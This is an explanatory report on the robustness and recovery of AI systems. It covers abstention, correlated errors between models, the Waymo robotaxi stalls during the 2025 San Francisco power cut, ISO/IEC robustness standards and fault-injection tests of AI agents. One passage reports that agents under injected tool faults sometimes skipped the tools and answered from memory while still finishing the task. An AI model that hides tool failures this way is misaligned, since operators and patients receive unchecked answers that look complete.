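Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when real problems are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 records are corrupt and the detector catches 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound records, that adds 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms are real. Staff who have to review every alarm will soon stop doing so. False alarms do less harm if each one only triggers another automatic check, such as comparing a test result with the patient's previous one.

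### Declining to answer

Abstention is a trade-off because someone has to handle the cases the model declines. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) defines the two usual measures. *Coverage* is the share of cases the model answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers. In the invented example below, a model declines the cases it is least sure of. If it answered every case, it would be wrong about 50 of 1,000 patients.

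| Cases answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Cases passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% | 0 |
| 800 | 15 | 1.9% | 200 |
| 500 | 5 | 1.0% | 500 |

Passing the first 200 cases to doctors removes 35 errors from the model's answers, but passing on another 300 removes only 10. Even the first step helps patients only if the doctors make fewer errors on those 200 cases than the model, which would have got 17.5 per cent of them wrong. If the doctors get 10 per cent wrong, the total number of errors falls from 50 to 35. If they are overworked and get 20 per cent wrong, the total rises to 55, even though the model's own error rate is much lower than before.

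The figures in the table also depend on the model usually being least certain where it is wrong. If its uncertainty were unrelated to its errors, declining 200 cases would leave about 40 errors among 800 answers, which is still 5 per cent. On corrupted hospital records, most methods tested by Ulmer and colleagues did worse than this.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested twelve methods on seven engineering problems. One problem was to predict the strength of concrete older than any in the training data, and another was to correct an air-quality sensor in winter with a model trained on warmer months. Each method gives a range that should contain the true value 95 per cent of the time. *Conformal prediction*, for example, sets the width of the range from the errors a model made on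 held-out cases. Its 95 per cent guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the held-out ones.

On data like the training data, the ranges given by the conformal methods contained the true value at least 94.6 per cent of the time. Under the hardest shifts, this share fell to an average of between 40 and 75 per cent for the eleven methods that always give an answer. Methods based on decision trees fell short because they kept the same range however far the input was from the training data. Gaussian processes, a statistical technique that can widen its ranges away from known data, sometimes captured every true value, but only with ranges twice as wide as the whole spread of values to be predicted, which is too wide to be useful.

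The twelfth method, a weighted form of conformal prediction, can abstain, and it did so on 85 per cent of the hard cases. Abstaining is reasonable when there are no comparable data, but it means the fallback has to handle most cases when conditions are unusual. A hospital or factory therefore can't size its fallback by the number of abstentions on a normal day. Even when the method did give a range for the strength of concrete, the range contained the true value only 67 per cent of the time.

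In the tests by Lawal and colleagues, careful tuning on the available data did not show which adjustments would help under hard shifts. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found a similar limit in ten methods that try to predict a model's accuracy on new data without knowing the right answers: they worked for some artificial corruptions, but not for the full variety of real changes. An abstention threshold that a provider chose using its own data is therefore only a starting point for a customer whose data differ.

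Language models also abstain too rarely. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) gave several of them medical questions with necessary information missing. GPT-4o abstained most often, in 38.2 per cent of cases. It is an old model, and newer ones seem to vary widely, judging by their responses to Arena's nonsensical questions. Free text, unlike a form, has no fields to check for missing entries, so the model's judgement matters more there.

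Studies do not even use terms the same way. *SHIFT-JEV* uses "coverage" to mean the share of cases answered, while Lawal's team uses it for the share of ranges that contain the true value. In August 2024, ISO/IEC registered a project for a technical specification, TS 25223, with guidance and requirements for quantifying uncertainty in AI systems. Its scope includes basic terminology, the characteristics of selected methods, and every stage of a system's life. It mentions no minimum performance under shift, and on the evidence above, a minimum that applied to all systems would be hard to set.

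### Two models, the same mistake

A second model can check the first, and the system can abstain when they disagree. If each model errs in 2 per cent of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.04 per cent of cases (0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004).

Now suppose that 30 per cent of each model's errors have a common cause, such as a bad laboratory value that reaches both. These shared errors make both models wrong in 0.6 per cent of all cases. Each model's other errors affect 1.4 per cent of cases and coincide by chance in another 0.02 per cent. Both models are therefore wrong in about 0.62 per cent of cases, more than fifteen times the rate for independent errors.

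| Share of each model's errors with a common cause | Both models wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 0.04% |
| 10% | 0.23% |
| 30% | 0.62% |
| 50% | 1.01% |
| All | 2.00% |

If 30 per cent of each model's errors have a common cause, those shared errors account for nearly all of the 0.62 per cent that go unnoticed. Halving all the other errors would only reduce that rate to about 0.605 per cent. The second model is still worth having because, when the answers are yes or no, comparing them reduces unnoticed errors from 2 to 0.62 per cent. The models disagree in about 2.8 per cent of cases, which go to a person.

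Developers rarely know what share of errors has a common cause, but they can measure how strongly the errors are correlated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relationship:

P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent. The example with 30 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3, which is realistic. When fifteen open models judged whether statements were true, the average correlation between two models' errors on false statements was about 0.25.

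In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, the obvious remedy of using models from different families did little to reduce the share of false statements that both models accepted. The tests used *probes*, simple classifiers that derive a verdict from a model's internal state instead of its text. With one type of probe, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements accepted by both models fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, that share rose slightly. The researchers conclude that choosing a more accurate checker matters more than choosing one from another family.

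This conclusion probably depends on how often the models err. In that study, they erred so often that chance produced about half of the shared errors. At an error rate of 2 per cent, chance would produce very few. The formula then gives a larger benefit, with the same drop in correlation reducing shared errors from 0.75 to 0.55 per cent of cases, or by about a quarter. Using models from different families may therefore help more when the models are accurate, if they still make different mistakes.

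Comparing two models' answers can't reveal an error when both give the same wrong answer, and accurate models tend to make similar errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, they did so 60 per cent of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. In a larger comparison of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

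Adding more models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. A standard formula converts *k* correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and adding more judges of this kind never raises that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The majority vote scored 72.0 per cent, practically the same as the best single judge, and on a second set of questions it scored 6.5 points lower than the best judge. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed,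 so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that if every model is wrong, no vote among them or rule for choosing between them can produce the right answer. All 67 models tested failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. Correlations between pairs of models had suggested a rate of only about 2 per cent, so testing models in pairs can underestimate how often they all fail together. However, 17 is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key or automatic grading would also look like a shared failure.

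Redundancy can reduce failures even when the redundant programs don't fail independently. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defence program, and found that the programs failed together far more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. In a million test cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected by chance. Still, when three programs voted, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131.

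Nogueira and colleagues found a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised the average share of fully solved problems from 88 to 91 per cent, less than half the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model had written all the versions, the vote achieved less than 30 per cent of the gain possible with independent failures. The programming language made little difference. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, and another model given the same text is likely to fail on those parts too.

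In the worst case, a second check can never give a different result from the first. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two supposedly independent checks on data from a satellite catalogue. Both used the same table of status codes, which contained mistakes, so no input could have made their results differ on a code. The mistakes were found only because the results "felt thin", which prompted a second look. Reading the catalogue's own documentation of the codes was one of the checks that worked. A second source of information is therefore often more useful than a second model. In the hospital, that source could be a repeat measurement or the patient's earlier results.

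Asking the opposite question can expose some shared errors when no second source is available. A model that accepts both "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72" must be wrong about one of them, and this can be detected without knowing the answer. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett's team found that this method exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of the errors shared by two models' text answers, depending on the data. The method misses models that are consistently wrong, and training a model to be consistent reduces its contradictions but not necessarily its errors.

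### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes a car asks a remote worker to confirm that it may go and waits for the reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion.

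Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The first lights failed around noon but caused the cars little trouble. Requests rose sharply at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

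Other records support the main points of Waymo's account but add details it leaves out. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports 62 retrievals by Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks, which fits the 96 per cent. (The article also mentions more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, but the filing counts stops, not cars.) Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had to move, while the city's agencies documented at least four such incidents in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The agencies also found that most reports of trouble came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service.

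Waymo does not say how many of the 7,000 crossings followed a remote worker's confirmation, so the total does not show how well the cars handle dark junctions on their own.

Stopping to ask was a fail-safe plan that works well for one car on a quiet street. It assumes that a stationary car is harmless, but such a car can block emergency vehicles. SFMTA lists an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo stopped it on the way, a fire crew that another car blocked, and a public transit vehicle that lost 41 minutes. The agencies caution that they cannot fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut.

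A stopped car can also do more harm when others have stopped, because drivers can usually get round one car but not a row of them. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a certain order, which is difficult if remote workers deal with each car separately.

The remote workers were a shared backup, and the power cut made many cars need them at once. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked less like a software failure in the cars than an "operational management failure". Waymo said at a hearing in March 2026 that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country, KQED reports. One operator for about 43 cars may be enough if the cars need help at different times, but this is the same assumption of independence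 that made two models look so safe in theory.

A queue can grow quickly once the assumption fails. Suppose 20 operators each answer one request a minute. At ten requests a minute, hardly any car waits. At 25, the backlog grows by five cars a minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting and the next one will wait 15 minutes. In practice the growth slows down, because waiting cars send no new requests. An average over a normal month would not show this risk.

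The same event weakened other backups. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, which remote help depends on, though Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests. Waymo's facilities also lost power, so it started recalling some cars at about 3 p.m. Then the hotline for emergency crews, which serves as a backup to remote help, reached capacity. The city's dispatchers made 31 calls to it, totaling more than two and a half hours, including one that lasted 53 minutes. A 2024 California law gave companies until July 2026 to provide a line on which emergency crews reach a person within 30 seconds.

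Waymo introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution during its early deployment, when it had far fewer cars. The rule became dangerous only because the fleet grew, so the city's agencies want emergency plans that scale with fleet size.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes a Waymo director as saying that cars in such a region no longer need to request help at dark traffic lights. This is a better remedy than hiring more operators alone, because it reduces the demand that caused the queue. But it removes a human check in unusual conditions, and it works only if the message reaches the cars, so a car that has lost its connection needs its own rule.

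The remedy is also specific to power cuts, because knowing where the lights are out does not help a car with an empty battery. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in San Francisco's traffic, and several ran out of battery (The Next Web, *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4*, 2026).

### When there is no harmless state

Some systems can't stop safely. An aircraft in flight has to keep flying, and a ventilator has to keep supplying air. A car can stop at a junction for a few seconds, but after several minutes it is an obstruction. Such systems have to keep running, with fewer functions or lower quality, until they can stop without causing harm. Engineers call a system *fail-operational* if it can do this after a fault.

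The designers first have to decide which function must survive. For a taxi, this is getting out of the way, even if passengers don't reach their destinations. A degraded mode could let the car cross the junction at walking pace and park at the nearest free kerb. The hospital's risk model could fall back on the scoring chart based on blood pressure and symptoms.

The degraded mode must not depend on whatever has failed. A car that needs a remote worker's permission to pull over cannot do so when the network is down. The car must be able to pull over using only its own sensors and a stored map, and it needs enough charge in reserve to reach the kerb. The scoring chart has to be available on paper or on a computer that does not use the hospital's network. Staff also have to practise using the chart, or they will first discover its problems during an emergency.

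Continuing is also risky, because the system acts with less information or supervision. Whether it is better than stopping depends mainly on how long each risk lasts. A car that blocks a junction becomes more dangerous with every minute, whereas a slow drive of 50 metres takes less than a minute. A sensible plan is therefore for the car to stop and request instructions from a remote worker, then move to the kerb if no answer comes within a minute. The worker can still prevent a mistake by answering in time, and a long queue of requests no longer leaves the car in the road. On a railway crossing, a minute may be too long, so the limit has to depend on where the car is. How dependable the degraded mode must be depends on the severity of the harm it prevents, which safety standards grade in levels.

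An operator can also reduce service across a whole fleet by refusing new passengers when the queue for remote help passes a set length, so that the available workers can get the cars already on the road to a safe place. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after the surge in requests. An automatic limit could have stopped new trips sooner, but the cars already waiting at dark traffic lights would still have needed a way to clear the junction without help.

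## How is it tested whether a system withstands errors and recovers from them?

Engineers test robustness by altering a system's inputs and measuring how much worse it performs. They test recovery by breaking part of the system and measuring how long the system takes to return to normal. ISO/IEC has published two documents on testing the robustness of neural networks and drafted a third. Recovery testing has established methods from ordinary software engineering and some recent experiments on AI agents, but no finished AI standard.

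### Proof, statistics and observation

Part 1 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series, the overview *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), sorts methods for assessing robustness into three groups. Statistical methods measure performance on a set of test data. Formal methods prove that a property holds for every input in a stated range. Empirical methods, such as field trials, rely partly on expert judgement, so another team may not get the same result. Each method covers only part of robustness, and evaluators usually combine several.

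If a system misses its robustness goals, the workflow in Part 1 has the team return to an earlier step, where they may change the metrics. This is reasonable if the metrics were badly chosen, but repeatedly changing the test until the system passes shows very little about how robust the system is.

ISO/IEC's Part 2 (2023) covers formal proof. Engineers describe the network as a mathematical function, state a requirement, and run a program that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. The invented logistic risk model for pregnant women is simple enough to check by hand. Its score is −3 plus 0.1 for each gram of protein per litre. Suppose an alarm sounds when the risk reaches 10 per cent. Because the risk always rises with protein, checking both ends of a range covers everything in between. From 5.2 to 5.4 grams per litre, the risk stays between 7.7 and 7.9 per cent, so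 a measurement error of up to 0.1 around the true value of 5.3 cannot set off the alarm. Engineers can also find the largest range over which the decision stays the same, which here is from zero to about 8 grams per litre.

Testing sample values cannot prove that a neural network withstands errors across a whole range of inputs, because the values between the samples go unchecked. Checking the two ends of the range is not enough either, because the output can rise and fall between them. One common technique computes upper and lower bounds through every layer of the network. If the final bounds are too wide, for example a risk between 5 and 12 per cent, the result is inconclusive. The computation is harder for large networks.

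Most proofs are also *local*: they cover one test sample and its surroundings. In the example from Part 2, a local proof would show that a network still labels one picture "car" after any rotation of up to 5 degrees, but each new picture would need its own proof. A *global* proof covers all possible inputs, but it is practical mainly where each input has a clear meaning, as in systems that prevent aircraft collisions. It is much harder to define which combinations of pixels or words are valid.

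Every proof also holds only for inputs inside the stated range. A proof for 0 to 20 grams per litre does not apply to a value of 456.56. Engineers can put a range check in front of the model to keep such values from reaching it.

### What the draft of Part 3 requires

Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), which covers statistical methods, is still a draft, so its requirements may change. The vote on it closed on 28 April 2026, according to a Serbian record of the project, and ISO's page lists it as under development.

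The draft describes four properties that testers can specify. Take an invented system that reads customers' complaints and sends each one to a department.

*Stability* means that the output does not change under a specified perturbation. A complaint about a late parcel should go to the deliveries team with or without a typo. *Sensitivity* concerns how far the output or the model's confidence moves. A typo might be allowed to lower the confidence from 90 to 85 per cent, but not to 50. (Part 2 defines sensitivity as the extent to which outputs vary with inputs, then adds a note that a more sensitive network is *less* likely to change its output, which looks like a mistake.)

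*Relevance* is about which parts of the input influenced the output, and whether a person finds that influence acceptable. It would be worrying if the classifier chose the deliveries team because of the customer's postcode and ignored the word "parcel". According to the draft, this analysis applies to one input at a time and depends on subjective judgement. *Reachability* applies to systems that act repeatedly, and is about whether a sequence of actions can lead to a given set of states. For example, two departments might keep passing a complaint back and forth indefinitely. Sampling can easily miss such a sequence, so the draft limits statistical tests of reachability to systems with few possible outputs.

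The draft also separates *in-domain robustness*, which concerns unusual conditions inside the domain of use, from *out-of-distribution robustness*, which concerns conditions outside it. Its example is a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. Background noise, a cheap microphone and technical terms borrowed from English are in-domain. Austrian German is outside the domain. Testing the recogniser on Austrian German shows what to expect, without committing the developer to supporting Austrian users. The same inputs in different proportions also count as out-of-distribution. If the developers assumed equal numbers of men and women, a group that is 80 per cent male may get different results.

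Testers have to measure each perturbation separately where possible, and then in meaningful combinations. They also have to set a threshold before the test and justify it in writing. Otherwise, testers who had already seen a drop of 3.5 points could find reasons to set the limit at 4. The draft doesn't specify a number, because a suitable threshold depends on the task and on good practice in the field.

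### A classifier that fails by half a point

Suppose the complaint classifier gets 94 per cent of 2,000 clean texts right, and 90.5 per cent of the same texts after testers add typos. The developers had allowed a drop of up to 3 percentage points. These figures and the breakdown below are invented.

| | Right with typos | Wrong with typos |
|---|---|---|
| Right on clean text | 1,790 | 90 |
| Wrong on clean text | 20 | 100 |

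The drop is 90 − 20 = 70 texts, or 3.5 points. Another sample of complaints would give a slightly different figure. Because both results come from the same texts, only the 110 that changed between right and wrong contribute to the uncertainty. With *b* = 90, *c* = 20 and *n* = 2,000, the standard error is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* ≈ 0.0052

or 0.52 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about twice that on either side, from 2.5 to 4.5 points. If the testers had used 2,000 different texts for the typos, the margin would have been 1.7 points instead of 1.0.

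The classifier fails under the draft's rule because its measured drop of 3.5 points exceeds the threshold of 3. The true drop may still be within the limit, since the interval includes 3, but the classifier should fail anyway because the provider has to show that the system is robust. However, the same rule would pass a classifier with a measured drop of 2.9 points, even though the evidence that it is robust is hardly stronger. A stricter rule would require the whole interval to lie below the threshold. With 2,000 texts, the measured drop would then have to be about 2 points or less.

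A small drop in accuracy can also hide a larger effect. The number of wrong answers rose from 120 to 190, an increase of 58 per cent. Typos changed whether the answer was right in 5.5 per cent of texts, so the classifier is less stable than a drop of 3.5 points suggests. If the typos had corrected as many answers as they made wrong, accuracy would not have dropped at all. After fixing the classifier, the developers should test it on new texts, because the fix may work only on these 2,000.

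### When a test finds no failures

A test with no failures can only put an upper limit on the failure rate. If a system fails with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. A team that sees no failures in 300 trials can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in a million, the team needs about three million trials without a failure.

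The trials have to be independent and similar to real use. Three hundred misspelt versions of one complaint aren't 300 independent trials, because a classifier that handles one will probably handle most of the others.

### Why input tests reveal little about recovery

*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) is an early attempt to translate the AI Act into tests for language models. For the robustness requirement in Article 15, it uses a well-known multiple-choice test of general knowledge and alters the questions with spelling errors, dialect and paraphrases. It also uses *contrast sets*, in which a small edit changes the correct answer. These are useful because a model that ignored every small change would do well on questions with typos but badly on contrast sets. Of the twelve models evaluated on the full set of tests, the smaller ones generally scored poorly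 on robustness and safety.

Guldimann and colleagues tested each model by itself because they did not assume access to the rest of any system. The results therefore do not cover the backups and fail-safe plans that Article 15(4) mentions.

Even with better questions, input tests would not measure recovery, because each question starts a new trial and a wrong answer ends it. Recovery takes time and depends on what the failure left behind, such as a queue of unanswered requests or a half-written record. A model that scores 94 per cent with and without typos may be part of a system that never reconnects after losing its data feed. The draft of Part 3 goes a little further than most input tests. If a system is supposed to hand over to an operator in unusual conditions, testers can measure how reliably it detects those conditions, but they would need a separate test to find out whether the operator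 can cope.

### Breaking things on purpose

*Fault injection* means introducing faults at chosen points and observing the effects. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous for engineers to wait for them.

*Chaos engineering* tests a live service by deliberately introducing faults. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) describes the procedure. Engineers state a hypothesis about how the service will withstand a fault, inject the fault, and compare the result with the hypothesis. Netflix's Chaos Monkey, for instance, shuts down servers at random to check that the system starts new ones automatically. Testing the live service avoids building a realistic copy, but it puts real users at risk. A hospital testing how its early-warning system handles the loss of laboratory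 data should probably use a copy.

Test results depend heavily on which faults are chosen. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a test for AI agents, records whether retrying can help with each fault. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) injects faults with a set probability at each step, so longer tasks have more of them. It separately tests plausible but wrong tool results, which raise no error message.

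In some tests, the test program determines part of the outcome. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) injects a fault into 20 per cent of calls by default. In its published pseudocode, the test program then retries each failed call up to three times, with fixed success probabilities of 30, 50 and 70 per cent. At these rates, 89.5 per cent of the faults clear regardless of what the agent does. The test can show how an agent handles the remaining 10.5 per cent, but not whether it would retry when it should.

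### Agents that finish the task badly

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) based the faults they injected on problems that developers had reported. They collected 57,240 discussions from public projects that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents. They used a language model to classify the failures in these discussions, then injected the resulting mix of faults. Most were explicit error messages, and the rest included wrong values, long delays and calls that never returned.

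The experiment ran each of 25 tasks three times with every combination of two open models from OpenAI, three agent frameworks and three test conditions, for a total of 1,350 runs. Faults lowered the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, but the agents still finished 93 per cent of their runs, compared with 98 per cent without faults. Among runs that finished in both conditions, the score still fell by 57 per cent, so an operator who counted only crashes and timeouts would have missed most of the damage.

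Some agents avoided the faults by not using the tools. In one run, the agent converted units from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task but only 1.2 for its use of tools. Answering from memory may be harmless when converting between kilometres and miles, but it would be dangerous when reporting a patient's latest laboratory result.

The larger model has about six times as many parameters as the smaller one but did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score. A moderate advantage for larger models remains possible, because the confidence interval is wide and both models come from one family. The choice of framework may matter more, but the evidence is also weak, because LangChain, the framework that lost the least, averaged 2.3 faults per run, while one of the others averaged 8.6.

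The experiment measures how well agents withstand faults, but barely tests whether they recover once a fault has passed. More than 90 per cent of the faults in the mix were permanent, and only 9 of the 1,905 that occurred were temporary or intermittent. The researchers note that public bug reports over-represent lasting problems. Some of the loss was probably also unavoidable, because even a perfect agent cannot do a task properly if a tool stays broken and no other tool has the data. Tian and colleagues ruled this out by ensuring that at least one way to reach the right answer remained.

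### A lost reply

Recovery is especially difficult when an agent tries to change something and never receives confirmation. Suppose an agent tries to add an alert to a customer's file and the connection drops before the reply arrives. If the agent tries again, it may create a duplicate, but if it assumes the first attempt worked, the file may have no alert.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested three safeguards against this. The first gives each action a fixed identifier so that the receiving system can ignore a repeat. An action is *idempotent* if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The second is a ledger in which the agent's software records each action before starting it and after finishing it. The third is *reconciliation*, in which the software checks with the receiving system after a crash to find out whether the action took place.

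Xu injected ten kinds of fault, including crashes at chosen moments, in 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux. The results were the same on both.

| Version | Repeated actions | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler versions without the three safeguards | 117 of 200 | Not comparable |
| Everything except the ledger | 0 of 300 | 200 of 300 succeeded |
| Everything except reconciliation | None seen | 100 of 100 crashes after the action left its outcome unclear |
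| All safeguards | 0 of 200 | 300 of 300 succeeded |

Preventing duplicates and recovering from errors are therefore separate abilities. The versions without a ledger or without reconciliation would have scored perfectly on a test that counted only duplicates.

No repeats in 200 trials implies a repeat rate below 1.5 per cent by the 3/*n* rule. The uncertainty is larger than this because the trials reused 42 distinct actions. The Windows and Linux runs used the same inputs, so the second run doesn't double the evidence.

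The version with all the safeguards ran at about one seventh the speed of the simplest version. But Xu had recorded the language model's responses beforehand, so the measurement excludes the seconds a model normally takes to respond. The slowdown would probably be less noticeable in real use. A more serious drawback is that the full version does not mark an action as finished until it has saved evidence of it. When Xu made saving the evidence fail, this safeguard left 75 of 100 trials unresolved.

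Results like these apply only to the faults and conditions tested. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites Vogel and colleagues, whose direct measurements of recovery reversed the conclusions of earlier published comparisons. The effect of a fault also varied from one failure to the next. One successful restart is therefore weak evidence that later restarts on the same day will succeed.

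### Failure rates and recovery times

Once a system is in use, its operator can measure failures over time. The simplest model assumes a constant failure rate, written λ (lambda). The probability of running for a time *t* without failure is then

*R*(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*)

Suppose a system fails 4 times in 2,000 hours and takes half an hour to recover each time. The failure rate is 4/2,000 = 0.002 per hour, and the *mean time between failures* is 500 hours. The probability of getting through 24 hours without failure is e^(−0.048), or about 95 per cent. *Availability* is the share of time in which the system works:

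500 / (500 + 0.5) ≈ 99.9 per cent

This amounts to nearly nine hours of downtime a year. Strictly, the 500 hours should count only the time the system was running, but the interruptions are so short that the difference is negligible.

A system with a mean time between failures of 500 hours has only a 37 per cent chance of running for 500 hours without failing. Four failures are too few to estimate the mean precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 195 to 1,835 hours, which corresponds to a 24-hour reliability of between 88 and 99 per cent.

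The average recovery time has similar problems. Three restarts of one minute and one of 117 minutes also average half an hour, but patients on a ward would notice only the long one. Operators should therefore report the longest recovery as well. They also have to decide when to start measuring. If they start when someone notices the failure, a system that gave wrong scores for three days before anyone noticed and then restarted in five minutes has a recorded recovery time of five minutes. Its measured availability will also be high if the monitoring only checks whether the system responds.

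### When the failure rate is not constant

A constant failure rate means that a system is as likely to fail in the next hour as in any earlier one. This is a reasonable assumption for random network faults, but not for a model whose inputs are drifting away from its training data. Such a model makes more mistakes as patients, products or vocabulary change, even though the model itself stays the same.

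The same four failures in 2,000 hours would also fit a failure rate that starts near zero and rises steadily. The expected number of failures by hour *t* would then be 4 × (*t*/2,000)², and the two assumptions lead to very different forecasts.

| | Constant rate | Steadily rising rate |
|---|---|---|
| Typical times of the four failures (hours) | 500, 1,000, 1,500, 2,000 | 1,000, 1,414, 1,732, 2,000 |
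| Reliability over the next 24 hours | 95% | 91% |
| Expected failures in the next 2,000 hours | 4 | 12 |

Testers can distinguish the two cases by the gaps between failures, which shrink when the rate is rising, but not by the total count. With only four failures, even the gaps are weak evidence, and it is usually better to measure the drift directly. The draft of Part 3 requires the operator to collect representative data from actual use at regular intervals and check whether the network still meets the original thresholds on that data, more often where the risk is higher. If the network keeps learning, testers must use both the old and the new data, because it may have got worse at what it could do before.

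The failure rate can also fall as developers fix defects, or jump when a supplier replaces a model. If one laboratory outage causes failures in fifty hospitals, those failures are not independent, so a formula for independent events will exaggerate how much the operator knows about the failure rate.

### Two standards in preparation

ISO/IEC is developing TS 25570, a technical specification for measuring reliability. The project began on 12 February 2025, according to the German standards body's record. The latest dated step in the Serbian body's record is from 27 May 2026, when a study of the working draft began. At this early stage, the committee has no draft to vote on.

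ISO/IEC's outline for the project lists several models in which the failure rate changes, including the Weibull and Gompertz models, rather than relying on a constant rate. One example is a study of self-driving cars in California that counted each time a test driver had to take over. The Gompertz model fitted the data from Waymo and Cruise well, while a Weibull model suited Pony AI's data and a third model suited Zoox's. Since the data from four companies with similar products required three different models, a standard can hardly prescribe one formula for all AI systems.

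In another example in the outline, banking software had passed extensive tests but had only a one in 100 million chance of running for an hour without failure. This is hard to believe, because at a constant failure rate the software would fail about every three minutes, and the tests should have revealed that.

The proposal for TS 25570 excludes both factual correctness and robustness from the assessment, which relies on failure logs. A system could therefore get a good reliability figure in a hospital with clean data and then fail in one with messier data. The provider would need a robustness test to discover this weakness.

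A second specification, TS 25864, will describe a framework, methods and "quantifiable metrics" for assessing resilience, according to its stated scope. National bodies began voting on the proposal on 19 November 2025, and the project began on 17 February 2026. The German record lists it as an approved work item, which means ISO/IEC has accepted the project but does not yet have a working draft. For now, the most relevant ISO/IEC document for testing whole AI systems is probably *Testing of AI* (2025), which applies general software-testing standards to AI, with tests chosen according to risk.

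*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to turn the Act's requirements into a checklist. Under resilience and reliability, it lists stress tests, drift detection, chaos engineering and backup components, which cover much more of the system than COMPL-AI does. But the only question under chaos engineering is whether somebody has tested resilience with injected faults, so a provider could answer yes even if the system failed the test. The checklist needs pass marks before it can show that a system is resilient enough.

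### Disturbances nobody listed

In all these tests, testers choose the perturbations and faults and when to inject them, so the results do not cover disturbances they did not think of. For example, Cloudflare could have tested its proxies against missing, damaged and late files without ever trying a file with more than 200 features. The 3/*n* rule does not remove this limitation, because it applies only to the mix of conditions in the trials.

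Testing a longer list of perturbations helps, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Twenty perturbations can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Some failures also appear only at a certain scale. A test with one driverless car at a dark traffic light would not have revealed the queue for remote help that formed in San Francisco when hundreds of cars needed it. The experiments on agents also leave out people. Neither Xu nor Iannillo and colleagues tested what happens when a tired operator receives the error message.

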